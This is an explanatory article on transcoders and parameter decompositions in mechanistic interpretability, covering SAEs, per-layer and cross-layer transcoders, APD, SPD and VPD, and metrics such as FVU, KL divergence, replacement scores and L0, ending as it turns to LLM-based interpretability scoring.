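# Benchmarking transcoders and parameter decompositions of neural networks

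## The methods: transcoders and parameter decompositions

Transcoders and parameter decompositions are two families of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations by which a neural network produces its outputs. Both split a trained network's computations into many small components, only a few of which matter for any one input. A transcoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to imitate one layer of the original. A parameter decomposition instead writes the original network's weights, the numbers set by training, as a sum of parts. Researchers apply both mainly to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

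### Layers, weights and neurons

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

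The equations omit the normalisation steps that rescale the vector. Each step only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers up to that point. A researcher can therefore replace one of those outputs with an approximation and run the rest of the network as before.

The attention layer moves information between tokens. Each of its heads compares a "query" vector from the current token with "key" vectors from the tokens it can see, turns the matches into weights, and adds the correspondingly weighted mix of "value" vectors to the current token's stream. The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time:

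$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, grids of trained numbers that turn one vector into another by multiplication. $W_1$ maps the stream into a wider space, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry of the result separately, and $W_2$ maps back. For example, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a four-layer language model with a stream of 768 numbers per token and 3,072 neurons in each MLP. Each layer has six weight matrices, four for attention and two for the MLP.

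A neuron is one entry of $\sigma(W_1 x + b_1)$. Row $i$ of $W_1$ is the direction that neuron $i$ reads from the stream, and column $i$ of $W_2$ is the direction it writes back. So a neuron consists of a read vector, a rule for when and how strongly it activates, and a write vector. Most of the components below have this structure, though some write to several layers. The exception is the earliest parameter decomposition, in which each component was a full set of weights for the network.

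Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one thing, which makes them awkward units for studying a network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) develops the leading explanation, that a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "is a place name") than it has dimensions. In one experiment, a small network was trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When they were absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners lie 72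 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour. The network has to tolerate this interference or filter it out, but the interference does little harm when two features seldom occur together. High-dimensional spaces can hold far more features, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. When features outnumber neurons, their directions cannot all line up with neurons, so each neuron ends up taking part in several features.

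This account is well demonstrated in toy networks but less well supported in large ones. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and point to work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons. The methods don't strictly depend on this explanation, since they need only the observation that neurons make poor parts and a way to look for better ones.

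### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) came first. It takes an activation $h$, which is the vector at some chosen point of the network, and rebuilds it from a small number of directions out of a large learned stock:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent, which reads from the direction given by its row of the encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and writes to the direction given by its column of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The number of latents is several times the dimension of $h$. Training reduces both the squared error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ and the number or size of the active latents.

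An SAE takes in an activation and reconstructs it. It can show what information is present at a point in the network, but not how the next layer uses it. Suppose a researcher wants to know how an SAE latent before an MLP affects one after it. Every path between them runs through the MLP's neurons, typically many at once, each with its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence may show that this latent helps activate a later one, but not whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish latent has that effect in other sentences.

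Their answer was to change the target. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) reads the input $x$ of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The architecture is that of an SAE, and only the quantity to predict differs. The result is a much wider MLP with few active neurons on any token, which can stand in for the original layer. The gain shows when two transcoders sit in different layers. Along the direct path through the residual stream, the contribution of latent $i$ in an earlier layer to latent $j$ in a later one is

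$$z_i\,\bigl(d_i\cdot e_j\bigr),$$

where $d_i$ is the direction the earlier latent writes and $e_j$ the direction the later one reads. The first factor depends on the text. The second is a fixed number that anyone can compute from the transcoders' weights, with no text at all, and it describes the connection for every input. Effects that travel through an attention head take a similar form once the researcher holds the head's attention weights fixed.

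*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) added one term to this design. A skip transcoder also passes the input through a plain matrix, with no sparsity at all:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

A skip transcoder has the same input and prediction target as a PLT, but it adds a matrix, $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$. This matrix can capture the nearly linear part of the MLP's behaviour, so the latents don't have to. The skip transcoder approximated the MLP better than the version without the extra matrix, with no loss in interpretability scores. However, $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ acts on every token and isn't divided into small parts, and the paper leaves its interpretation to future work.

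A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers all the MLP layers at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give each latent one layer to read from and let it write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the output of that layer's MLP, the equations are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}x^\ell\bigr), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

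The prediction for layer 3, for instance, is the sum of what the latents in layers 1, 2 and 3 write there. Training minimises the squared errors summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty, so the layers must be trained together. When a network builds up the same result over several consecutive layers, one latent can account for all of them, whereas a set of PLTs would need a latent in each layer. However, the method needs a separate decoder matrix for every pair of a reading layer and a layer that it writes to.

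Replacing a network's MLPs with the predictions of a trained CLT or set of PLTs gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues use this model to draw attribution graphs, which show the latents active on one prompt and the estimated effect of each on the others and on the output. They warn that the replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original model to produce its outputs.

### Ways to keep most latents at zero

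All of these networks need a way to keep only a few latents active, and the choice affects any comparison between them. Suppose that on some token, five latents have the values 3.0, 1.5, 0.9, 0.2 and −1.0 before the activation function. ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest, so four latents stay active. Any further sparsity has to come from a penalty on the size of the activations (the $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ above), which also shrinks the useful ones. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, sets values below it to zero, and leaves larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 1.0, only the first two latents stay active, and they keep their full values. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the others to zero, so the designer chooses the sparsity directly.

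BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary by token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the method as keeping the $n\times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens. With four tokens and $k=2$, one token might use five latents and another only one. This makes a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in its batch, which is unsuitable when the network is in use. After training, the method instead uses a fixed threshold, which is estimated by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch.

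None of these devices is both exact and flexible. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing several CLTs trained on the same 36-layer model, with a target of 360 active latents per token across all layers. The JumpReLU version stalled at 452 because its penalty fades as the count nears the target. A BatchTopK version met the target in training but fell to 289 once fixed thresholds replaced the batch rule. The thresholds were too high because they were averaged over batches in which a latent had been unusually active. The paper's own variant fixes the total per token and lets its split across layers vary. The number of active latents can therefore differ between two transcoders with the same nominal sparsity, or between training and use of the same transcoder.

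### Weights as a sum of parts

A parameter decomposition starts from the weight matrices themselves. The more recent versions write each matrix $W$ as

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each product $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. It maps an input $x$ to $(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c$, which is the vector $u_c$ scaled by how much of the direction $v_c$ is present in $x$. The remainder $\Delta$ is the difference between the original weight matrix and the sum of the subcomponents, so adding it always recovers the original matrix exactly. Training keeps $\Delta$ small.

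Every matrix can be split exactly into a sum of rank-one parts, with no more parts than it has rows or columns. Singular value decomposition does this with read vectors that are perpendicular to one another, and write vectors that are too. Bushnaq and colleagues mention it as an analogy, but their method differs in two ways. They allow more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, because a layer that handles features in superposition performs more operations than it has dimensions. They also choose the subcomponents by their effect on the network's final output, which depends on all the nonlinear steps after the matrix.

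What makes the description sparse is a number for each subcomponent on each token, its causal importance $g_c$, between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that a researcher could shrink or delete the subcomponent on that token and the network's output would stay the same. A value of 1 means that it has to stay at full strength. Measuring this directly would take far too many runs of the network, so a separate small network learns to predict it. The predictions then set limits on masks, the factors by which the method scales the subcomponents down. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, define the mask as

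$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad r_c\in[0,1],$$

so that $m_c$ can fall anywhere between $g_c$ and 1. With the remainder included, in the form that *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) uses for a later variant, the masked matrix is

$$W' = \sum_{c=1}^{C} m_c\,u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta\,\Delta$$

Training runs the network with $W'$ in place of $W$ and penalises any change in its predictions. A second penalty pushes the importances towards zero. Without it, the predictor could avoid the first penalty by assigning full importance to every subcomponent on every token.

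Importance in this sense depends on a subcomponent's effect on the final output. The input may have a large projection onto the subcomponent's direction $v_c$, and the subcomponent may write a large vector, but its importance can still be 0 if later layers suppress the effect.

### A two-by-two example

Take a network that consists of a single matrix, with two features in its input. Feature P points along $(1,1)$ and feature Q along $(1,-1)$. The matrix splits into two subcomponents, A and B:

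$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}
=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{A}
+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{B}$$

When only P is present, the input is $(1,1)$. Its dot product with A's input direction is $1+1=2$, so A outputs $(4,2)$. Its dot product with B's is $1-1=0$, so B outputs zero. The total output is $(4,2)$ whether B's mask is 1, 0 or 0.37, so B has importance 0. A has importance 1 because lowering its mask would change the output.

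When P and Q occur together, the input is their sum, $(2,0)$. Now A writes $(4,2)$ and B writes $(2,-2)$, for a total of $(6,0)$. Halving B changes the result to $(5,1)$, and deleting it gives $(4,2)$. Both subcomponents have importance 1.

The same matrix also splits by columns, into $(3,0)^\top(1,0)$ and $(1,2)^\top(0,1)$. This sum is also exact, but the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ now each need both subcomponents, while $(2,0)$ needs only one. If 45% of inputs contain P alone, 45% Q alone and 10% both, the first split uses 1.1 subcomponents on average and the column split uses 1.9. If most inputs contained both P and Q, the column split could use fewer. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) makes the general point that a weight matrix has many decompositions, and the weights alone do not determine which one matches what the model does. The choice depends on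 the data and on what else a method requires of the subcomponents.

### The four aims

Bushnaq and colleagues state four such demands, and each of them rules out a way of cheating that the other three would let through.

The first is parameter faithfulness, which means the parts must add up to the original weights. Matching the network's behaviour would be a weaker test because different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, as Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*.

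The second is minimality, meaning that each input should require as few parts as possible. The two splits of the little matrix differ in minimality.

The third aim is mechanistic faithfulness, which here means that every subset of the parts that contains the needed ones must be enough to reproduce the output. This is a much stricter test than deleting all the unneeded parts together. If we add two more subcomponents to the example, $K=(5,0)^\top(1,1)$ and $-K$, the sum is still $W$. On the input $(1,1)$ the two cancel, so deleting both leaves the correct output, $(4,2)$, but deleting only $-K$ gives $(14,2)$. Under the strict test both therefore count as needed, and the decomposition is penalized for them. Without this third aim, the first aim would also be easy to satisfy, because one could fit any new matrix $M$ that gives roughly the right outputs, add the leftover $W-M$ as an extra part,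 and declare the leftover unneeded.

The fourth is simplicity. In the example, leaving $W$ whole as a single component would explain nothing, even though the parts would add up and every subset containing that component would be enough. Only one component would ever be needed, so the average would fall from 1.1 to 1. Limiting each part to rank one prevents this, but it does not settle what simplicity is. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that their way of measuring it is the best.

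### From APD to SPD to VPD

Researchers published three methods towards these aims within sixteen months. Braun and colleagues published Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025, aiming for faithfulness to the weights, minimality and simplicity. Each component was a full set of weights for the whole network, so a single component could span several layers. For each input, APD estimated how much every component mattered using gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with a small change in the component. It then summed the $k$ components with the highest estimates, ran the network on that sum alone, and trained the components so that the output matched the original network's. A further penalty pushed the components towards low rank. Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms were known.

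The June 2025 paper on Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) lists three obstacles to scaling APD to larger networks. First, a hundred APD components take a hundred times the memory of the network. Second, APD recovered the right mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings, including $k$, the expected number of active components, which is unknown in advance for a real model. Third, gradient estimates are often a poor guide to what happens when a part is removed. SPD replaced the full-size components with rank-one subcomponents, each inside one matrix. It also replaced the gradients and the fixed $k$ with the learned causal importance, which it tested by drawing the masks at random between $g_c$ and 1. The drawback is that SPD splits a mechanism that spans several matrices, or has a rank above one, into pieces that must be grouped afterwards. On the paper's toy networks, the grouping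 was easy to see.

With thousands of subcomponents, random masks will hardly ever hit the combination that damages the output most. The adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) of April 2026 therefore adds masks that an optimiser chooses to make the output as wrong as possible, within the limits set by the importances. The method treats a subcomponent as unneeded only if the output stays reasonably accurate under these masks.

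VPD's second main change is a new penalty that favours simpler subcomponents. Two subcomponents that write the same direction but serve unrelated purposes can merge without exceeding rank one, since $u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u(v_1+v_2)^\top$. If the two purposes never arise on the same input, the penalty on importance does not discourage the merge. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions, where a subcomponent did one job when the input pointed along its read vector and another when the input pointed the opposite way. The new penalty grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often a subcomponent is needed, so two specialised subcomponents incur a smaller total penalty than one that does both jobs. Smaller changes include a different network for predicting importance and an explicit procedure for grouping subcomponents, which was seldom needed. With these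 changes, the method scaled to a small but complete language model of 67 million parameters.

### A new function or the old weights

A transcoder is a new function trained to imitate an MLP layer from examples of its inputs and outputs. It learns its own latents, their thresholds and the directions they write. Bushnaq and colleagues object that because this function has a different form from the MLP, it is hard to relate to the network's actual weights and nonlinearities, and gives little help in editing those weights. A parameter decomposition instead breaks down the network's existing weights and keeps its nonlinearities unchanged.

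Transcoders and parameter decompositions are not sharply distinct. In the formulation of Cao and colleagues, a weight component consists of a read vector, a gate that determines when the component is active, and a write vector, and a transcoder is a special case. Ignoring biases, a ReLU latent contributes $(e_i\cdot x)\,d_i$ when $e_i\cdot x$ is positive and nothing otherwise, which has the form of a masked subcomponent whose read vector also determines the gate. Parameter decompositions, like transcoders, rely on a trained network that is not part of the original model, in their case to predict causal importance. VPD and its predecessors remain distinctive in requiring their components to sum to the original model's weights.

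Activating every subcomponent of a VPD decomposition, together with the remainder, reproduces the original network exactly, so any loss of accuracy comes from leaving parts out. A transcoder has no setting that does this, and its error combines the effect of sparsity with the limits of its imitation. The components also differ in scope, so ten active components per token represent a different amount of computation in each method. A PLT latent spans a whole MLP layer, from its input across the nonlinearity to its output. A CLT latent may write to every MLP layer from its own to the last. A VPD subcomponent belongs to one of the two matrices on either side of the nonlinearity.

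## How faithfulness, sparsity and interpretability are measured

A good decomposition reproduces the network accurately, uses few components on any one token, and has components that people can understand. Researchers measure each of these properties in several ways, and a method can do better than others on one measure but worse on another.

### Errors in a layer and errors in the prediction

The simplest check on a transcoder compares its output with that of the MLP layer it imitates. Let $y$ be the layer's output on a token, $\hat y$ the transcoder's prediction, and $\bar y$ the average of $y$ over the data. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

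$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert y-\bar y\rVert^2},$$

where both sums run over tokens. A score of 0 is a perfect match. A score of 1 is no better than predicting the average every time, and a poor approximation can score above 1.

FVU measures error at one layer, and only on the text researchers use to compute it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the network's and go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Running the replacement model produces such inputs, because each transcoder receives a residual stream that earlier transcoders have slightly distorted, which never happened in training. The errors can then build up from layer to layer.

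Researchers therefore measure the effect on the network's predictions separately, as the increase in cross-entropy loss from the original network to the replacement model. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log q(t)$, where $q(t)$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token $t$. With natural logarithms, an increase of 0.1 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens fell by about 10%. For scale, Bushnaq and colleagues also plot the loss from setting every MLP output to zero.

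Researchers can also express the replacement model's loss as pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of the original network's training compute that had been used when the network reached the same loss. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed had a final loss of 2.71. A loss of 2.72 corresponds to 82% of the compute, and a loss of 2.94 to only 12%. The percentage drops steeply because late in training, even a tiny improvement takes a lot of compute. A score of 12% means only that the replacement model has the same loss as the network at that early stage, not that it resembles the network in other ways. Bushnaq and colleagues add that comparing different networks assumes that their developers used the training compute about equally well.

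A replacement model can match the original's loss and still make different predictions. Suppose the original gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the replacement model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the first token is the one that follows. Both have a loss of 0.69 on this token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two sets of probabilities directly:

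$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where $p$ is the original's distribution and $q$ the replacement model's. It is 0 only when the two are identical, and about 0.42 in the example. This makes KL the more direct measure of output faithfulness. Like the loss, though, it is an average over some body of text, so a low value can hide rare large failures.

Ameisen and colleagues also use a coarser measure, the share of prompts on which the replacement model and the original have the same most likely next token. To leave out easy tokens, they test only prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. Results from this test are therefore not comparable with results from ordinary text.

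FVU and KL can rank two approximations in opposite orders, because FVU counts squared error equally in every direction while KL counts only errors that affect the model's output. Suppose an MLP's output varies along two perpendicular directions, with variance 9 along the first and 1 along the second, and later layers use only the second. An approximation that gets the first direction right and always predicts the average for the second has an FVU of 0.1, but loses all the information that later layers use. An approximation that does the reverse has an FVU of 0.9 and a KL divergence of 0. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found this kind of reversal in a real model, where a layer's most active neurons, after a learned linear correction, gave a lower KL than transcoders but a much higher FVU.

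Each measure also tends to favour methods trained on something close to it. PLTs and CLTs are usually trained on layer errors, while VPD is trained on the network's final output. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that comparing the methods by loss alone is arguably unfair to transcoders for this reason, and they also ran a second comparison with matched objectives.

### Faithful to the output, the weights or the steps

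The papers on APD and SPD use the word "faithfulness" for a property that has nothing to do with predictions. They mean that the components add up to the original weights, which the later VPD paper calls parameter faithfulness. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues measure it, as Braun and colleagues did for APD, by the mean squared difference

$$\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}=\frac1N\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(W^l_{ij}-\sum_c U^l_{ic}V^l_{cj}\Bigr)^2,$$

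where $l$ runs over the weight matrices and $N$ is the total number of weights in the network.

Parameter faithfulness is weak evidence that the components are the right ones, since any exact split of a matrix has it, even a split into arbitrary pieces. When VPD's remainder $\Delta$ is included, the score is perfect however badly training went. A more informative test removes the remainder, keeps all the subcomponents active, and measures how much worse the network performs. This test produced the loss of 2.72 given above, compared with 2.71 for the original network. Transcoders have no score for parameter faithfulness.

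A decomposition is mechanistically faithful if it correctly describes the steps a network takes from input to output. A decomposition could match every output, and its components could even sum to the network's weights, yet it could still misidentify the computation that produced a particular answer. Researchers can't read the true steps directly from a large network, so they test predictions that should hold if the description is correct.

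### Deleting components

VPD's training objective also serves as a test of mechanistic faithfulness. The strictest version takes the worst case over all permitted masks:

$$\max_{m_c\in[g_c,\,1]} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p\,\Vert\,p_m\bigr),$$

where $p$ is the original network's prediction and $p_m$ is its prediction with the masks $m$ on its subcomponents. A gentler version draws the masks at random and averages.

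An optimiser may not find the worst case, so the score depends on how long it searches. For the main VPD decomposition, the KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. A low value means only that the search found nothing worse in the steps it ran, and comparing two decompositions requires using the same search for both. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not be desirable, which leaves open how much resistance a decomposition should have.

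This test doesn't work for transcoders, because deleting a latent doesn't correspond to any particular change in the original weights. Ameisen and colleagues perturb the activations instead. For a given prompt, they add each layer's reconstruction error back to the replacement model as a constant and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. This "local replacement model" matches the original exactly on that prompt, so any later difference must come from how the two models respond to the perturbation. They perturb both models in the same way, by pushing the residual stream along a latent's read direction or a random direction, or by changing an earlier latent. They then compare the resulting changes in activations at each subsequent layer, using cosine similarity and normalised squared error.

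Agreement on this test is better evidence about mechanism than a matching output, but the test has limits. A random perturbation may put the network into states it never enters on real text, where disagreement matters less. Small discrepancies also compound over the layers, so high similarity one layer after the perturbation is little evidence of similarity five layers later. And because attention patterns stay fixed in both models, the test can't reveal errors in modeling how the network computes them.

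### Comparing slopes

Another test uses the Jacobian, the matrix of a layer's first-order responses to its input. Entry $(i,j)$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For a PLT with a ReLU or TopK activation, away from the points where latents switch on or off, it is simply

$$\hat J(x)=\sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i e_i^\top,$$

so each active latent contributes one rank-one matrix, built from the direction $e_i$ that it reads and the direction $d_i$ that it writes. Shabalin and Piotrowski compute the cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP's own Jacobian $J(x)$. Treating the two matrices as long vectors, that is

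$$\cos(J,\hat J)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}\hat J_{ij}}{\lVert J\rVert\,\lVert\hat J\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity between Jacobians can reveal when an approximation gets the right output from the wrong input. For example, a layer might output its first input, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, while its approximation outputs the second, $g(x_1,x_2)=x_2$. If the two inputs are equal throughout the data, $g$ has an FVU of 0. But the Jacobian of $f$ is $(1,0)$ and that of $g$ is $(0,1)$, so their cosine similarity is 0.

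The example also shows how a low score can mislead. The functions differ only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, which never happens in this data, so someone who cares only about such data might accept $g$. The measure treats all input directions alike, including those along which real activations hardly vary. A high score applies only to small changes around the tested inputs in a single layer, and it does not reflect the overall size of the response.

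### Recovering known vectors

If researchers know a network's true components, they can check directly whether a method finds them. They need either a toy network with a known solution or a network built to have recognisable parts. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a language model in which only a few neurons are active at a time, and took its neurons as the reference. The usual measure is mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). With true vectors $u_1,\dots,u_N$ and learned vectors $r_1,\dots,r_D$,

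$$\mathrm{MMCS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\cos(u_i,r_j).$$

The formula averages the similarity between each true vector and the learned vector closest to it. A value of 1 means that every true vector has a learned vector pointing in exactly the same direction.

Superfluous learned vectors can't lower MMCS and may raise it. In two dimensions, if 36 learned vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, every direction is within 5 degrees of one of them, so MMCS is at least 0.996 whatever the true vectors are. A dictionary can't cover a space of hundreds of dimensions like this, but extra vectors may still raise the score. Korznikov and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the SAE and the transcoder the same number of latents, 8,192, which is also the number of neurons in the layer. Two true vectors can also share a closest match, so a fairly high MMCS doesn't guarantee that the method separated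 them.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so a learned vector pointing in the same direction as the true one but half as long still scores 1. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also report the mean L2 ratio for SPD, which is the length of each best-matching learned vector divided by the length of its true vector, averaged over the true vectors. A ratio below 1 indicates shrinkage, which some sparsity penalties cause.

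Recovery tests give the most direct evidence, but only for networks whose components are already known. Success on a toy network shows that a method can find the components there. Its success on an ordinary language model would depend on whether that model has the same sort of components.

### Scoring an attribution graph

An attribution graph for one prompt has nodes for the input tokens, the active latents and the possible output tokens. It also has error nodes, which represent the part of each MLP's output that the transcoders fail to reconstruct. Ameisen and colleagues developed two scores that measure how much of the computation passes through latents that a researcher could interpret and how much comes from the errors.

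They first take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. Calling the resulting matrix $A$, with one row per target and one column per source, they compute

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

An entry of $A^2$ adds up the strengths of all two-step paths between two nodes, an entry of $A^3$ does so for three-step paths, and so on. An entry of $B$ therefore gives the total influence of one node on another, summed over all paths.

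The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that runs all the way from the input tokens through latents. The completeness score asks of each node how much of its input comes from something other than an error node, and averages the answers with more weight for nodes that influence the output more. As a small example, let the output node receive 0.8 of its input from a latent and 0.2 from an error node, and let the latent receive 0.5 from an input token and 0.5 from another error node. The only complete path has strength $0.8\times0.5$, so the replacement score is 0.4. For completeness, the output node has weight 1 and the latent has weight 0.8, its influence on the output:

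$$\frac{1\times 0.8+0.8\times 0.5}{1+0.8}\approx 0.67.$$

Completeness gives credit for a partly explained path, whereas the replacement score discounts the whole path for every error along it. If each node gets 10% of its input from errors, the replacement score is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, for a path through two latents and about 0.48 for a path through six. Completeness is 0.9 for both. A decomposition whose graphs have shorter paths therefore gets a higher replacement score even if its latents are no more accurate. Ameisen and colleagues report average path length, the strength-weighted average number of steps from input token to output, as a separate measure of how simple a graph is.

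A high score on either measure shows only that the errors have little influence in the graph, not that the latents follow the network's own steps or that anyone can interpret them. Shabalin and Piotrowski observe that the unmodified MLPs score a perfect 1.0 on replacement, because a graph that includes every neuron has no errors to represent. They therefore compare neurons and transcoders at the same number of active components. Using absolute values also distorts the scores, because two strong inputs that cancel each other still count as strong influences.

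"Completeness" has an almost opposite meaning in some other work on circuits, the small sets of components behind a particular behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues take the probability that the model gives to the expected next token and define

$$F=\frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}},\qquad C=\frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}.$$

$P_{\text{full}}$ is the intact model's probability, $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability with all neurons outside the circuit set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability with only the circuit's neurons set to zero. $F$ measures faithfulness, in the sense of matching the output, and should be near 1. It can exceed 1 if the neurons outside the circuit were lowering the probability of the answer. $C$ measures completeness and should ideally be 0, because removing the circuit should remove all of the behaviour.

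### The counting problem

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active components per token. For a transcoder, a latent is active when its value is above zero. For a parameter decomposition, researchers count the subcomponents with a causal importance above some threshold, which may be zero. Latents and subcomponents differ in scope, so explanations with the same L0 may not be equally simple.

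This example assumes a four-layer model with a residual stream of 768 numbers and MLPs of 3,072 neurons, the dimensions of the VPD model, and 20 active units per module for each method. A module here is one layer's set of latents for a transcoder, or one weight matrix for a parameter decomposition. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured in an experiment.

| Way of counting | PLT | CLT | Parameter decomposition |
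|---|---|---|---|
| Active units per module | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Active units per MLP reconstruction | 20 | 50 on average | 40 |
| Active parameters, all four MLPs | 122,880 | 215,040 | 614,400 |

The second row gives the number of units that contribute to one MLP's output. A PLT uses the 20 latents of the MLP's layer. In a CLT, 20 latents contribute to the first layer's output, 40 to the second's, 60 to the third's and 80 to the fourth's, for an average of 50. A parameter decomposition uses 20 subcomponents for each of the MLP's two matrices.

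For the third row, a PLT latent has a read vector and a write vector of 768 numbers each, or 1,536 parameters in total, and 80 latents are active. A CLT latent has one read vector, plus a write vector for its own layer and each later one, so a first-layer latent has 3,840 parameters and a fourth-layer latent has 1,536. A subcomponent always has 3,840 parameters, because one of its vectors lies in the residual stream and the other in the wider neuron space. There are 160 active subcomponents.

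By the last count, the parameter decomposition's total is five times the PLT's. To match the PLT, it could keep only four active subcomponents per matrix. But its total of 614,400 is only about 3% of the number of parameters in the four MLPs, and each subcomponent is a smaller step in the computation than a latent. There is no neutral way to settle which count is right, so Bushnaq and colleagues plot their comparison of VPD with transcoders under all three.

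All three counts are incomplete. L0 excludes a skip transcoder's extra matrix, which in the example would have 589,824 parameters per layer, or about 2.4 million in total. That is about 19 times the total for the PLT's active latents. The network that predicts causal importance is also not counted.

L0 also does not account for how many components there are to choose from. Specifying which 20 latents are active takes about 60 more bits with 32,000 latents than with 4,000. This matters because larger dictionaries often achieve a better L0 through feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace one broad latent. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the extreme case, a transcoder with a separate latent for every data point in its training set. Only one latent would be active on each data point, and it would explain nothing. They therefore also count the "alive" components, those active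 at least once in a million tokens, and check whether that number rises with the capacity of the decomposition.

### What the judge sees

Researchers measure the interpretability of thousands of components by using a large language model (LLM) in place of most human judgement. In description-based scoring, one LLM reads passages that activate a component, usually with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description. Another LLM, or the same one in a fresh prompt, receives only the description and new passages, and predicts which passages activate the component.

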